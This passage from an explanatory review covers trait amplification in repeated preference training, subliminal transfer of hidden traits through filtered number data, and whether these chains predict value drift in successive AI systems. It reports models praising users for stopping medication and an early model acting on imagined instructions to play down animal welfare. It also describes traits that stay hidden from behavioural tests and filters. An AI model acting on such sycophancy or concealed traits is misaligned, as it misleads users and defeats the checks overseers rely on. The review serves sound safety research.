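At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.63. A small β therefore permits large changes, because moving the model further from the reference can still lower the loss a lot.

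### Continued and restarted preference chains

In Roe and colleagues' preference chains, the chosen answers came from the previous generation and the rejected answers from the original model. Nobody compared the two for quality. This setup represents users who always prefer the latest model's answers.

The researchers implanted each trait in Qwen3-4B with 100 pairs, then used between 40 and 160 pairs in every later generation. In continued chains, the lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per generation. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, while misalignment hardly changed. In an online summary, Roe and colleagues also list sycophancy among the traits that grew, but their paper reports preference chains only for the other four.

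In the lucky and bliss chains, the earliest generations scored about the same as the original model. The pairs had changed the model, but the 12 questions barely detected the change until later rounds made it visible. A developer who tested only the seed model would have concluded that the training had not implanted the trait.

When Roe and colleagues restarted every generation from the original model, the lucky and misanthropy scores did not rise significantly. Amplification appeared only when they kept the learning rate constant instead of letting it fall during training and also used a large dataset for each generation. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second generation. Their results for all three kinds of training were:

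| Training | Restarted chains | Continued chains |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Rare growth, except for hopelessness | Much the same for hopelessness |
| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 | No growth found |
| Preference pairs | Mostly no growth | Growth for most traits |

Traits grew reliably only when the researchers both carried the weights over and trained on preferences.

### Where the push comes from

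Roe and colleagues attribute the growth to compounding pressure, because every round trains the model to be more like its predecessor and less like the original. For this reason, they call the result "not too surprising" in their summary. We can check this explanation more closely using the formulas for preference training.

When a model trains on an unbiased sample of its own answers, the expected change from the first training step is zero. Training on an answer raises its probability and lowers the probability of others, since the probabilities must add up to 1, and these effects cancel on average. Any change in that step comes from chance in the sample. This helps explain why continued fine-tuning did not reliably amplify traits, although hopelessness grew so often that chance alone seems an unlikely explanation.

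At the start of a preference round, training raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones with equal weight. In a continued chain, the chosen answers are the model's own, so their effects roughly cancel one another, leaving the push away from the original model's answers. The cancellation is not exact because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8. In a restarted chain, training begins from the original model, which produced the rejected answers, so the effects of those answers cancel instead, leaving a push towards the predecessor's answers.

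The same preference pairs therefore have different effects depending on the starting model. When a model is trained to imitate its predecessor, the push weakens as the two become alike, but training it to move away from the original model has no such stopping point. The experiment sets the direction of growth, because the original model always supplies the rejected answers.

Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two generations back. The lucky trait still grew reliably, so the rejected answers do not have to come from the original model. They expect the trait to grow whenever the model writing the chosen answers shows more of it than the model writing the rejected ones. This variant still relies on the most important assumption, that newer is always better.

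The calculation changes if each round trains for long enough to reach the minimum of the loss. When one model always supplies the chosen answers and another the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. If answers differ only in whether they show the trait, a restarted chain then obeys

oddsⱼ / odds₀ = (oddsⱼ₋₁ / odds₀)^(1/β)

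where odds₀ are the original model's odds of showing the trait. Suppose the original shows it in 5% of answers and the seed model has double those odds, or 9.5%. With β = 0.4, the next generation reaches 23% and the one after that 80%. With β = 1, every generation would stay at 9.5%, which is exact idempotence, and with a larger β the trait would fade.

Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, so fully trained restarted chains should have shown amplification. Their rounds were probably much too short for that. With 160 pairs and two pairs per step, a round had 80 steps, and the peak learning rate was a fifteenth of the one they used for fine-tuning. Each generation in a restarted chain therefore got only one short round of preference training, while continued chains accumulated training across rounds. The longest restarted rounds used 600 pairs with a constant learning rate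 and raised the lucky score only slightly. This is some evidence against runaway growth in restarted chains, but 300 steps may still be far too few to reach the minimum.

Restarting protects better against a judge with a fixed preference. In Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the best model depends only on the reference model, β and the judge's reward. If every round starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, every fully trained generation will be the same. In the earlier example, where selection doubles the odds of a flattering answer, five continued rounds raise flattery from 10% to 78%, while a restarted chain would stay at 18%.

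### When the judge likes long answers

Ren and colleagues ran a preference chain with an actual judge, using the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and the recipe in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). In each round, the current model wrote several answers to a prompt and another language model ranked them by helpfulness. They used the highest-ranked answer as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one. This training is "on-policy", meaning the model learns from answers it has just written.

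Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the design itself did not favor moving away from the original model. If the judge had ranked answers at random, the training updates would have cancelled out on average. Yet the answers kept getting longer and became much longer than those of a fine-tuned baseline and of a model trained once by reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 also preferred the new answers to the baseline's more and more often.

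Ren and colleagues then told the judge that it was "a laconic agent" that preferred concise answers. The answers still got longer, but more slowly, and remained about as helpful. When they made the demand for brevity much stricter, helpfulness fell sharply. They interpret helpfulness and brevity as two filters, and no answer that short can pass both.

They attribute the growth to a bias in the model that repeated learning amplifies, as their theory predicts. The judge may be a more direct cause. According to *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024), language models that judge answers tend to favour longer ones, and for some models the reward rises linearly with length. A judge with that preference would lengthen the answers in every round, even if the model that wrote them had no such bias. Changing the judge's instruction changed the outcome while the model and training method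 stayed the same, which confirms that the judge mattered. Ranking only answers of equal length would show how much growth remains without the judge's preference for longer ones.

Longer answers can also be better, and GPT-4, which measured helpfulness, may also favor length. The concise chain's answers were shorter and still did well, which suggests that GPT-4 was not rewarding length alone. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition, because the two methods differ in more than the number of rounds.

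An instruction to the judge works only if the developer already knows which bias to name. Length is easy to notice, measure and penalise. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) penalised it by changing the training method in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that other biases may grow unnoticed, and they have no method for restraining those.

### Growth at the cost of coherence

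In fine-tuning chains, amplified traits usually came with damaged text. One chain with the superstitious optimism trait reached nearly the maximum score by writing little except luck emojis, such as clovers and sparkles, which the judge apparently accepted as an extreme form of the trait. Llama models with the hopelessness trait repeated "I'm sorry", and Qwen models with the same trait repeated single words or copied the question. In the document chains, misaligned text became a series of short insults. Some of the increase in trait scores therefore comes from models breaking down in ways that resemble the trait.

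Roe and colleagues call this breakdown a natural shield, since a model that has gone so far wrong is of little use. Sycophancy is an exception. In the chains where it grew, the models praised users for stopping their medication or running up credit card debt, and never advised against it. The praise followed a repetitive template, but the answers remained fluent. The shield also protects only against extremes, because a score can rise by 15 points and still be far from the level at which text breaks down.

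The judge's coherence score fell only a little in most runs of the continued preference chains, although average sentence length had fallen sharply by generation 4 in the example the researchers examined. One blissful answer to a question about panic consists almost entirely of sentences such as "Let it pass" and "You're the shore". The push away from the original model can strengthen any difference between the two models' answers, not just the implanted trait, so a change in sentence length may grow along with the bliss.

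The researchers also estimated how many plausible next words a model has at each point in an answer. In the lucky preference chains, this number rose as the trait grew, so the models were not repeating one stock answer. The number dropped sharply after the second or third generation in the three runs that lost much of their coherence. All three used a small β and at least 120 pairs per generation, the settings that allow the largest change in a round.

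The most blissful models give such unusual answers that Roe and colleagues think developers would not deploy these models, even though the judge rates the answers as coherent. That safeguard depends on someone reading the answers. If the judge that scores coherence also decided which models to deploy, it could approve a very blissful one.

### Twelve questions and a few small datasets

A score based on 12 questions is noisy. Suppose each model answers each question once, and each answer's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between two models' averages then has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Even if a trait stayed constant, its measured change would exceed the 15-point threshold about 3% of the time in any one generation, and more often across several. Under these assumed figures, noise could produce a good part of the 12 cases among the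 270 document chains. It could not produce a rise from 2 to 99, or a steady climb over many generations in most of the preference runs.

The opposite error is also possible, because a trait may grow too slowly to reach the threshold before the chain ends. Larger datasets would make slow growth easier to detect because they reduce chance differences between generations. The bliss chains with 250 or 1,000 answers are the best evidence against slow growth, but they cover only one trait and a limited number of generations.

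The models come from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The experiments that fine-tuned models on chat answers included one with 70 billion weights, but the preference experiments used only Qwen3-4B. The recommendation to use restarts therefore rests on restarted preference chains that tested about two traits in one small model. Every conversation was a single question and answer, and no generation was trained on fresh human data.

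Roe and colleagues argue that their design made amplification more likely than it would be in practice. The seed examples were extreme and all later data came from models, conditions they chose because they had found no amplification in more realistic ones. This argument is reasonable for fine-tuning, at least for abrupt growth of a single trait. It applies less well to preference training, where the outcome depends on how consistently people or judges reward a trait. Users might prefer a slightly more agreeable model but dislike a very agreeable one, in which case growth would stop where their preference reverses.

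As a precaution, the paper suggests limiting the number of preference rounds that build on one another. In their later summary, the researchers call restarting every round the cleanest defence, but probably unrealistic because developers would lose the improvements from earlier rounds. They also propose, but have not tested, alternating preference training with fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset. This would let a model keep what it has learned while pulling it back towards the curated examples in every round.

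## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that does not mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their study in 2026. A developer who read the data in Roe and colleagues' chains could have spotted the trait and removed the answers that showed it, but subliminal learning leaves nothing obvious to remove.

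In one experiment, a teacher model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers. In a replication, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher received 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and replied with a list beginning 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student, a copy of the same original model without the owl instruction, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists. It then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

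The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or reasoning steps, but it is more reliable in some models than in others. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it in the openly available Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals: the cat, the penguin, the panda and the phoenix.

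### Why teacher and student need a common origin

In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same base model or were closely matched in behaviour. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition.

Let *t* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. For small changes, a model's outputs on a given set of prompts shift by about J × (change in weights), where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the base model's by J*t*. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher changes its weights by

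s = η JᵀJt

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

t · s = η |Jt|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the weights that make the teacher prefer owls also affect the numbers it generates, even slightly, imitating those numbers moves the student towards those weights. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only a tiny step, and it does not establish whether the student moves far enough to change its favourite animal.

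Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined what the student learns in practice by studying activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Telling a model to love cats had much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also changes which digits the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats, but the changed digits are enough for a model with the same base to learn a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's change along this vector, more than half of the cat-related behaviour disappeared. Steering could not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and preferences for these animals did not transfer through numbers either.

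Traits can sometimes pass between models built on different base models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of this kind. Transfer is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes the answers that refer to the teacher's favourite. But the remaining answers keep subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often spot, so this is closer to ordinary learning from content.

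### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Researchers often save memory by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze each table of weights W₀ and train a correction made from two thin tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The rank *r* is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

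Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle LoRA ranks (8 for cats, 64 for owls, eagles and wolves) and vanished under full fine-tuning, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only under low-rank training, but they interpreted this as part of the mechanism, because students learned the steering vector more weakly and less consistently under full fine-tuning.

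Feng and colleagues found that transfer had peaked at middle ranks because all ranks were trained with the same learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Training repeatedly on a small set did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

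These figures come from the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, so they show how strong the effect can get rather than how strong it is in a typical run. They are still enough to reject the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. Full fine-tuning needs far more data, but a developer who uses models to write the data can easily produce it.

### Ten generations of number lists

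All of these experiments stop after one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the step ten times in three restarted chains of Qwen2.5-7B. They made each teacher by fine-tuning the base model on 90 question-and-answer pairs, with questions such as "Tell me about your ideal evening" and answers that were all about owls. Each teacher then continued 30,000 number lists. A filter kept only replies made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and the next generation trained on them, so only the teacher ever trained on text about owls.

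Vo and colleagues tested each generation with 20 new questions that required choosing an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover, and took three answers to each. A program counted the answers containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". A human rater checked 340 answers without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed with the program every time on whether the model expressed a preference for owls.

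All the teachers' answers mentioned owls. Across the three chains, the share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% at generation one and 21.1% at generation ten (20%, 18% and 25% in the individual chains). The generation-ten share was still far above that of the base model, which mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

The trait weakened most between the teacher and the first student, but that step also changed the training data from sentences about owls to numbers alone. Each later generation learned from the same kind of data as the one before, and the decline was slower.

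### A measure taken inside the model

Vo and colleagues also measured each model's activations with a probe. For each teacher, they recorded how its activations differed from the base model's just before it answered questions about animals. The average difference gives a direction, which they call *v* once they have scaled it to length 1. A student's score is how far its own activations have moved from the base model's along that direction:

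score = v · [activations of student − activations of base]

Suppose a model has only two activations instead of thousands, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning has moved the student by (3, 4). The student's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the teacher scores 8, the student has kept 63% of the teacher's shift. Vo and colleagues scored each chain along a direction taken from the other two teachers, to avoid building the chain's own peculiarities into its test.

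The figures below are averages over the three chains, and the probe scores come from layer 24 of the model's 28 layers. The bottom row is calculated from ratios that Vo and colleagues published.

| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning owls, default system prompt | 100% | 56% | 21% |
| Probe score, default system prompt | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| Answers mentioning owls, empty system prompt | 80% | 1% | 0% |
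| Probe score, empty system prompt, as a share of the teacher's default score | about 63% | 25% | 17% |

Between generations one and ten, mentions of owls fell by more than half and the probe score by less than a quarter. A likely reason is that an answer names an owl only if the owl beats every other animal. A modest loss of internal push can then flip many answers. For illustration, suppose the probability of a mention follows an S-shaped curve:

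log-odds of mentioning owls = −6.5 + 9 × probe score

With these numbers, chosen to fit the two generations, a score of 0.75 gives 56%, a score of 0.58 gives 22%, and the base model's score of 0 gives about 0.1%.

The teachers' 90 training answers about owls were also short and enthusiastic, so a probe direction built from the teachers could include that style as well as the trait. When Vo and colleagues used a direction built only from the base model's response to questions about owls, the average score in two of the three chains was no longer clearly above zero by generation ten. Part of what persists may therefore have little to do with the trait.

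### Silence without the system prompt

Every student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant. When Vo and colleagues left the system prompt empty, none of the 180 answers at generation ten mentioned owls, but the probe score was above zero for every question in every chain. They conclude that a trait can be present inside a model without showing in its behaviour.

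In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students showed an acquired preference mainly under the system prompt they had trained with. A student trained to like wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained under the default prompt, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. Students appear to associate the preference with words that were present throughout training.

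A positive probe score is still weak evidence that the trait is present. Removing the prompt also cut the score by about 70%. Under the empty prompt, the S-shaped curve above predicts two or three mentions in 180 answers at generation one and one at generation ten. The students produced two at generation one and none at generation ten. The curve is only a rough guide, since it predicts a mention rate of 30% for the teachers under the empty prompt, and their actual rate was 80%. But it shows that a weak internal shift could explain why there were so few mentions, without any mechanism that hides a strong shift.

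A fourth chain gives another reason for caution. Its teacher answered most number prompts with text about owls, so few replies passed the filter, and its students hardly acquired the trait. Yet under the default prompt, their probe scores were about as high as the silent students' scores under the empty prompt. Under the empty prompt, the fourth chain's students scored close to zero.

Vo and colleagues addressed this problem with a steering test. They took the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the base model's, and added it to the untouched base model's activations while it wrote answers. With the strongest steering they report, the base model mentioned owls in 21% of its answers with the default prompt and 19% with the empty one. It never mentioned owls when they used a student from the failed chain, or one from a control chain that had never had an owl-loving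 teacher. So the students' internal change contains something specific to owls, and a model can express it even with an empty prompt.

But Vo and colleagues measured that change under the default prompt, where the students do mention owls, so the test does not show what the students' activations contain when the prompt is empty. Steering with the change measured under the empty prompt would answer that question. The change added in steering was also large, nearly as big as the activations.

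*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a model that handles both text and pictures. After training on numbers, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's favourite thing. When the students supplied the text input for an image generator, it drew favourite animals more often, but favourite colours and art styles rarely became more common. The internal shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the thing. In text, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-lovers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did clearly affect the answers for owls and the colour crimson. An internal measure can therefore detect that a topic has passed from teacher to student without predicting what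 the student will favour.

### Slow decay or a floor?

Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the share of answers mentioning owls, one that falls to zero and one that levels off:

- decay to zero: 0.57 × 0.91^t
- decay to a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73^t

where *t* is the generation. The curves give similar values over the range they tested but soon separate:

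| Generation | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 56% | 21% | | |
| Decay to zero | 52% | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| Decay to a floor | 55% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

The curve with a floor fits somewhat better overall, though the last observed value is already below that floor. Vo and colleagues treat the floor only as a hypothesis. The probe scores showed no sign of levelling off, but the share of its predecessor's score that each model kept rose with each generation, from about 95.5% in the early generations to 98.5% in the later ones. If that trend continued, the score would still be 45% of the teacher's at generation 100.

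Each student here learned from thousands of number lists, so the theory of restarted chains would predict a slow decline. A permanent floor would be harder to explain, because the base model almost never mentions owls.

The three chains are also a selected sample. Vo and colleagues chose one teacher in advance and the other two because most of their replies passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so a randomly chosen teacher could easily have failed at the first step. The control chain ran for only two generations, so it cannot show what ten rounds of number training do by themselves. The experiment covers a single harmless trait, in one model, with one LoRA setting. Nobody knows whether a harmful or more complicated disposition would fade at the same rate.

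### Filters and behavioural tests as safeguards

The trait passed ten times through a filter that admitted only digits and punctuation, which is about as strict as a content filter can be. Checking data for mentions of a trait is therefore not enough when teacher and student share a base model.

The filter did have an indirect effect, because it blocked transfer from the teachers that mentioned their trait most often. One teacher that Vo and colleagues trained at rank 64 mentioned owls in about 83% of its replies to number prompts. Only 15% of its replies passed the filter, and its student mentioned owls in one answer out of 60. The shortage of data does not fully explain this result, because a student trained on the same number of lists from a teacher that mentioned owls less often named them in 15% of its answers. A filter of this kind therefore favours teachers whose trait does not show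 in their data. A developer who replaces the rejected replies by generating more may also strengthen the transfer, given what Feng and colleagues found about the amount of data.

Behavioural tests could not distinguish the teachers that would pass on the trait from those that would not, because all eight mentioned owls in every answer. At generation ten, a test with an empty system prompt would have cleared every student, although a fifth of their answers showed the trait under the default prompt. A more reliable test would repeat each question under the system prompt used in training, the one planned for deployment and several others, but it would still miss traits that nobody had thought to ask about.

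Vo and colleagues' probe does not remove that limitation, since building it requires teachers known to have the trait. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method for unknown traits. They have a suspect teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare the changes in weights. Changes due to skills should vary from task to task, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear to the same degree each time. The method therefore favours directions with a high mean and a low variance. If three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along another, dividing mean by variance gives 150 for the first and about 0.6 for the second. Exaggerating the weight change along the chosen direction makes the model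 talk about the trait unprompted, so a person can recognise it. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way, and removed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method would miss a trait that varied as much between datasets as the skills did.

Developers can also try to prevent the transfer during training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised students for departing from the base model's word predictions, and gradually reduced the penalty. In students that learned from a teacher's worked mathematics problems, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. Mathematics accuracy improved almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0). Rewording the prompts and freezing some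 of the model's layers worked less consistently.

This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that penalties strengthen transfer. Most of their penalties limited how much the weights changed, which may push a student towards the simplest change that reproduces the teacher's numbers, and that change may be a general liking for cats. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty instead discouraged the student from reproducing the teacher's peculiarities. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because Feng and colleagues also strengthened transfer in preference training with a penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of its reference model. Until someone compares the two approaches on the same data, a developer cannot assume that keeping a student close to its base model will stop it from picking up a hidden trait.

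## Whether these chains predict value drift in successive AI systems

Value drift is change in what successive AI systems favour or aim at that their developers did not intend. A preference for owls lasted through ten rounds of training on numbers, and superstitious optimism grew when a small model went through repeated preference training. Getting from such results to a forecast of value drift takes four premises:

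1. Successive systems learn largely from their predecessors' outputs.
2. Something that favours the bias persists from one generation to the next.
3. Correction is too weak to offset it.
4. What grows is a value, not a surface feature such as length or word choice.

If all four hold, values should drift. Values could also drift if successors learned nothing from predecessors, for example because a developer trained each release harder than the last against the same biased judge. In that case, the chain experiments would not be the reason to expect drift.

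### How much passes on and how hard something pushes

A simple model shows how the premises interact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

next bias = r × present bias + s

Here *r* is the fraction of the present bias that reaches the next generation, and *s* is a constant push that every generation adds. The chain settles where the next bias equals the present one, at s / (1 − r). With s = 2, that is 5 if r = 0.6 and 20 if r = 0.9. If r = 1, nothing fades and the bias grows without limit. Starting from zero, the bias develops as follows:

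| Generation | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| r = 0.9 | 2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 20 |
| r = 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | No limit |
| r = 0.9, 30% of training signal neutral | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the bottom row, 30% of each generation's training data has no bias, so the rule becomes 0.7 × (0.9 × present bias + 2). The bias then settles at about 3.8 instead of 20, because the dilution repeats in every generation. With the same dilution, the chain with r = 1 would settle at 4.7.

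In a restarted chain, *r* depends on how much of a trait the data alone can pass on. In the owl chains, the decline after the first student matches an *r* of about 0.9 with no push. If the only push comes from the original model's prior, *s* equals (1 − r) × prior, so the chain settles at the prior regardless of *r*.

In a continued chain, *r* starts close to 1, so even a small push adds up. Roe and colleagues created such a push by always marking the newer model's answers as better in their preference pairs.

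A selection step adds a push to either kind of chain. It can also have the same effect as an *r* above 1 while a trait is rare, as the filter that favoured flattery did. Such growth has to slow down near the top of the scale, so the straight-line model fails there.

Real development differs from the experiments in most of the things that determine *r* and *s*:

| | Typical chain experiment | Commercial development |
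|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Original model or predecessor, as the researchers choose | Rarely published |
| Model-written data | Usually all of the data | Part of the mix, in unpublished proportions |
| Fresh human data | Usually none | Large collections of web pages and other text |
| Written description of intended values | None | Used by some developers |
| Judge | None, or one fixed rule or model | Several reward signals, which developers revise |
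| Tests before release | Measure the chain without altering it | Can lead to further training |

### How much of a successor comes from its predecessors

Developers train on model-written text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its published report on how it made and tested the models, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among their training sources. The other sources are public information from the internet and public and private datasets. Earlier models also contribute during preference training, where they write or rank the candidate answers, as Roe and colleagues note.

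An accident at Anthropic shows that an earlier model's outputs can change a new one. The web data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which researchers had given an earlier Claude model fictional instructions, such as playing down animal welfare for a company called Jones Foods. The transcripts omitted these instructions. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, an early version of the model responded as if it had received them, even when the user had only said hello. Anthropic attributes this to the number of transcripts and to their distinctive format, which resembled that of later training data.

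Applying these chains to successive AI systems assumes that each system learns largely from its predecessors, which nobody outside the companies can check. Anthropic gives no percentage for synthetic data, and its phrase "other models" does not necessarily mean earlier versions of Claude. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public disclosures, finds that they describe training data mostly in general terms.

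Developers say even less about whether new models start from old weights. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "model dependencies" as "not applicable". If that entry covers earlier models that a new one builds on, Opus 5 did not start from the weights of a released predecessor. A model trained this way resembles a link in a restarted chain, except that its starting point also changes, because newer web data contain more model-written text. A developer who keeps updating one model on fresh user preferences is closer to running a continued chain. Both probably happen, and the experiments give more reason to worry about continued updating.

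### What could keep pushing in the same direction

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best documented case of a persistent push, in which successive models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response was therefore about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as any other response. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for training the personality tended to score answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. During training, creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, and they increased by nearly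 the same proportion without it.

OpenAI describes a loop that starts when a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic. The model produces the tic more often, and when developers fine-tune a model on its outputs, that model produces the tic even more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

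The increase in GPT-5.5 looks like inheritance through the goblin examples in its training data, but the faulty reward could also have produced it. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the problem to that reward, so the reward may still have been in use. OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the examples, or one with the examples but without the reward, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

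Judges could add another lasting bias if they prefer text from their own model family. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher ratings, while the effect in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This suggests little open favouritism in the latter two, but the test does not cover judges that could prefer their own model family's style without being told who wrote the text.

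The main argument against this premise is that developers change judges, rewards and products all the time. If *r* is 0.9 and the push is still 2 in size but points up or down at random in each generation, the average bias stays at zero, and individual chains typically end up about 4.6 points from zero instead of 20. The push toward goblins stayed constant for several releases only because nobody had noticed it. A lasting push is therefore most plausible where a preference is hard to notice or where it benefits the developer, as when users reward a model for agreeing with them.

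### Whether correction is strong enough

In the simple model, neutral data removed four fifths of the bias, although it wasn't chosen to reduce bias. Developers can do more than dilute the bias, because they know which values they want. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the values and conduct it intends Claude to have. The constitution stays the same unless people edit it, so developers can use it to steer every generation towards the same values, however far the previous model has drifted.

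A model still has to interpret the text, though. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. If one model interprets a rule too leniently, its successor learns from that interpretation, so the error can pass down the chain even though the document stays the same. People who review the examples can catch this, but only if they disagree with the model's interpretation and notice the difference.

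The constitution also does not guarantee that models will agree with it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that this was the first of its models to criticise a rule in the constitution. The rule requires the model to obey certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. Criticising a rule is not the same as breaking it, but the model's expressed values still changed despite the written specification. The change appeared between generations, so it is not an example of a predecessor's opinion growing stronger.

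Anthropic found the change because it tests models before release. For Opus 4, it wrote 207 instructions for automated auditors, AI agents that hold long conversations with a new model and try to provoke bad behaviour. It runs them on every new generation. The February system card for Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) also covers sabotage, dishonesty and whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

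Such tests stop drift only if they use a suitable baseline. The Opus 4 card often compares the model with recent predecessors. For example, it describes one vulnerability as only slightly worse than in prior models. Suppose a developer investigates any rise of at least 5 points over the previous release. In the chain with r = 0.9 and s = 2, no single rise exceeds 2 points, so the bias approaches 20 without prompting an investigation. If the developer compared each release with the original model instead, the 5.4-point rise by the third generation would prompt one.

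Tests can also miss a trait, as when Vo and colleagues' student models never mentioned owls under an empty system prompt. Because Opus 4 had seen the leaked transcripts, Anthropic could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment. The auditors are usually Claude models too. Anthropic varied which model did the auditing to avoid shared blind spots, but models from one family may still share them.

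The recorded repairs mostly worked, with some delay. Anthropic largely stopped Opus 4 from imagining instructions by training it on answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had not learned from the transcripts. Here an older model was used to correct a newer one, whereas the drift argument assumes that older models pass on their faults. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

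Both repairs addressed behaviour that looked odd to anyone who read the answers. The premise that correction is too weak seems false for visible traits, but there is too little public evidence to judge it for traits that users like and no test covers.

### A habit or a value

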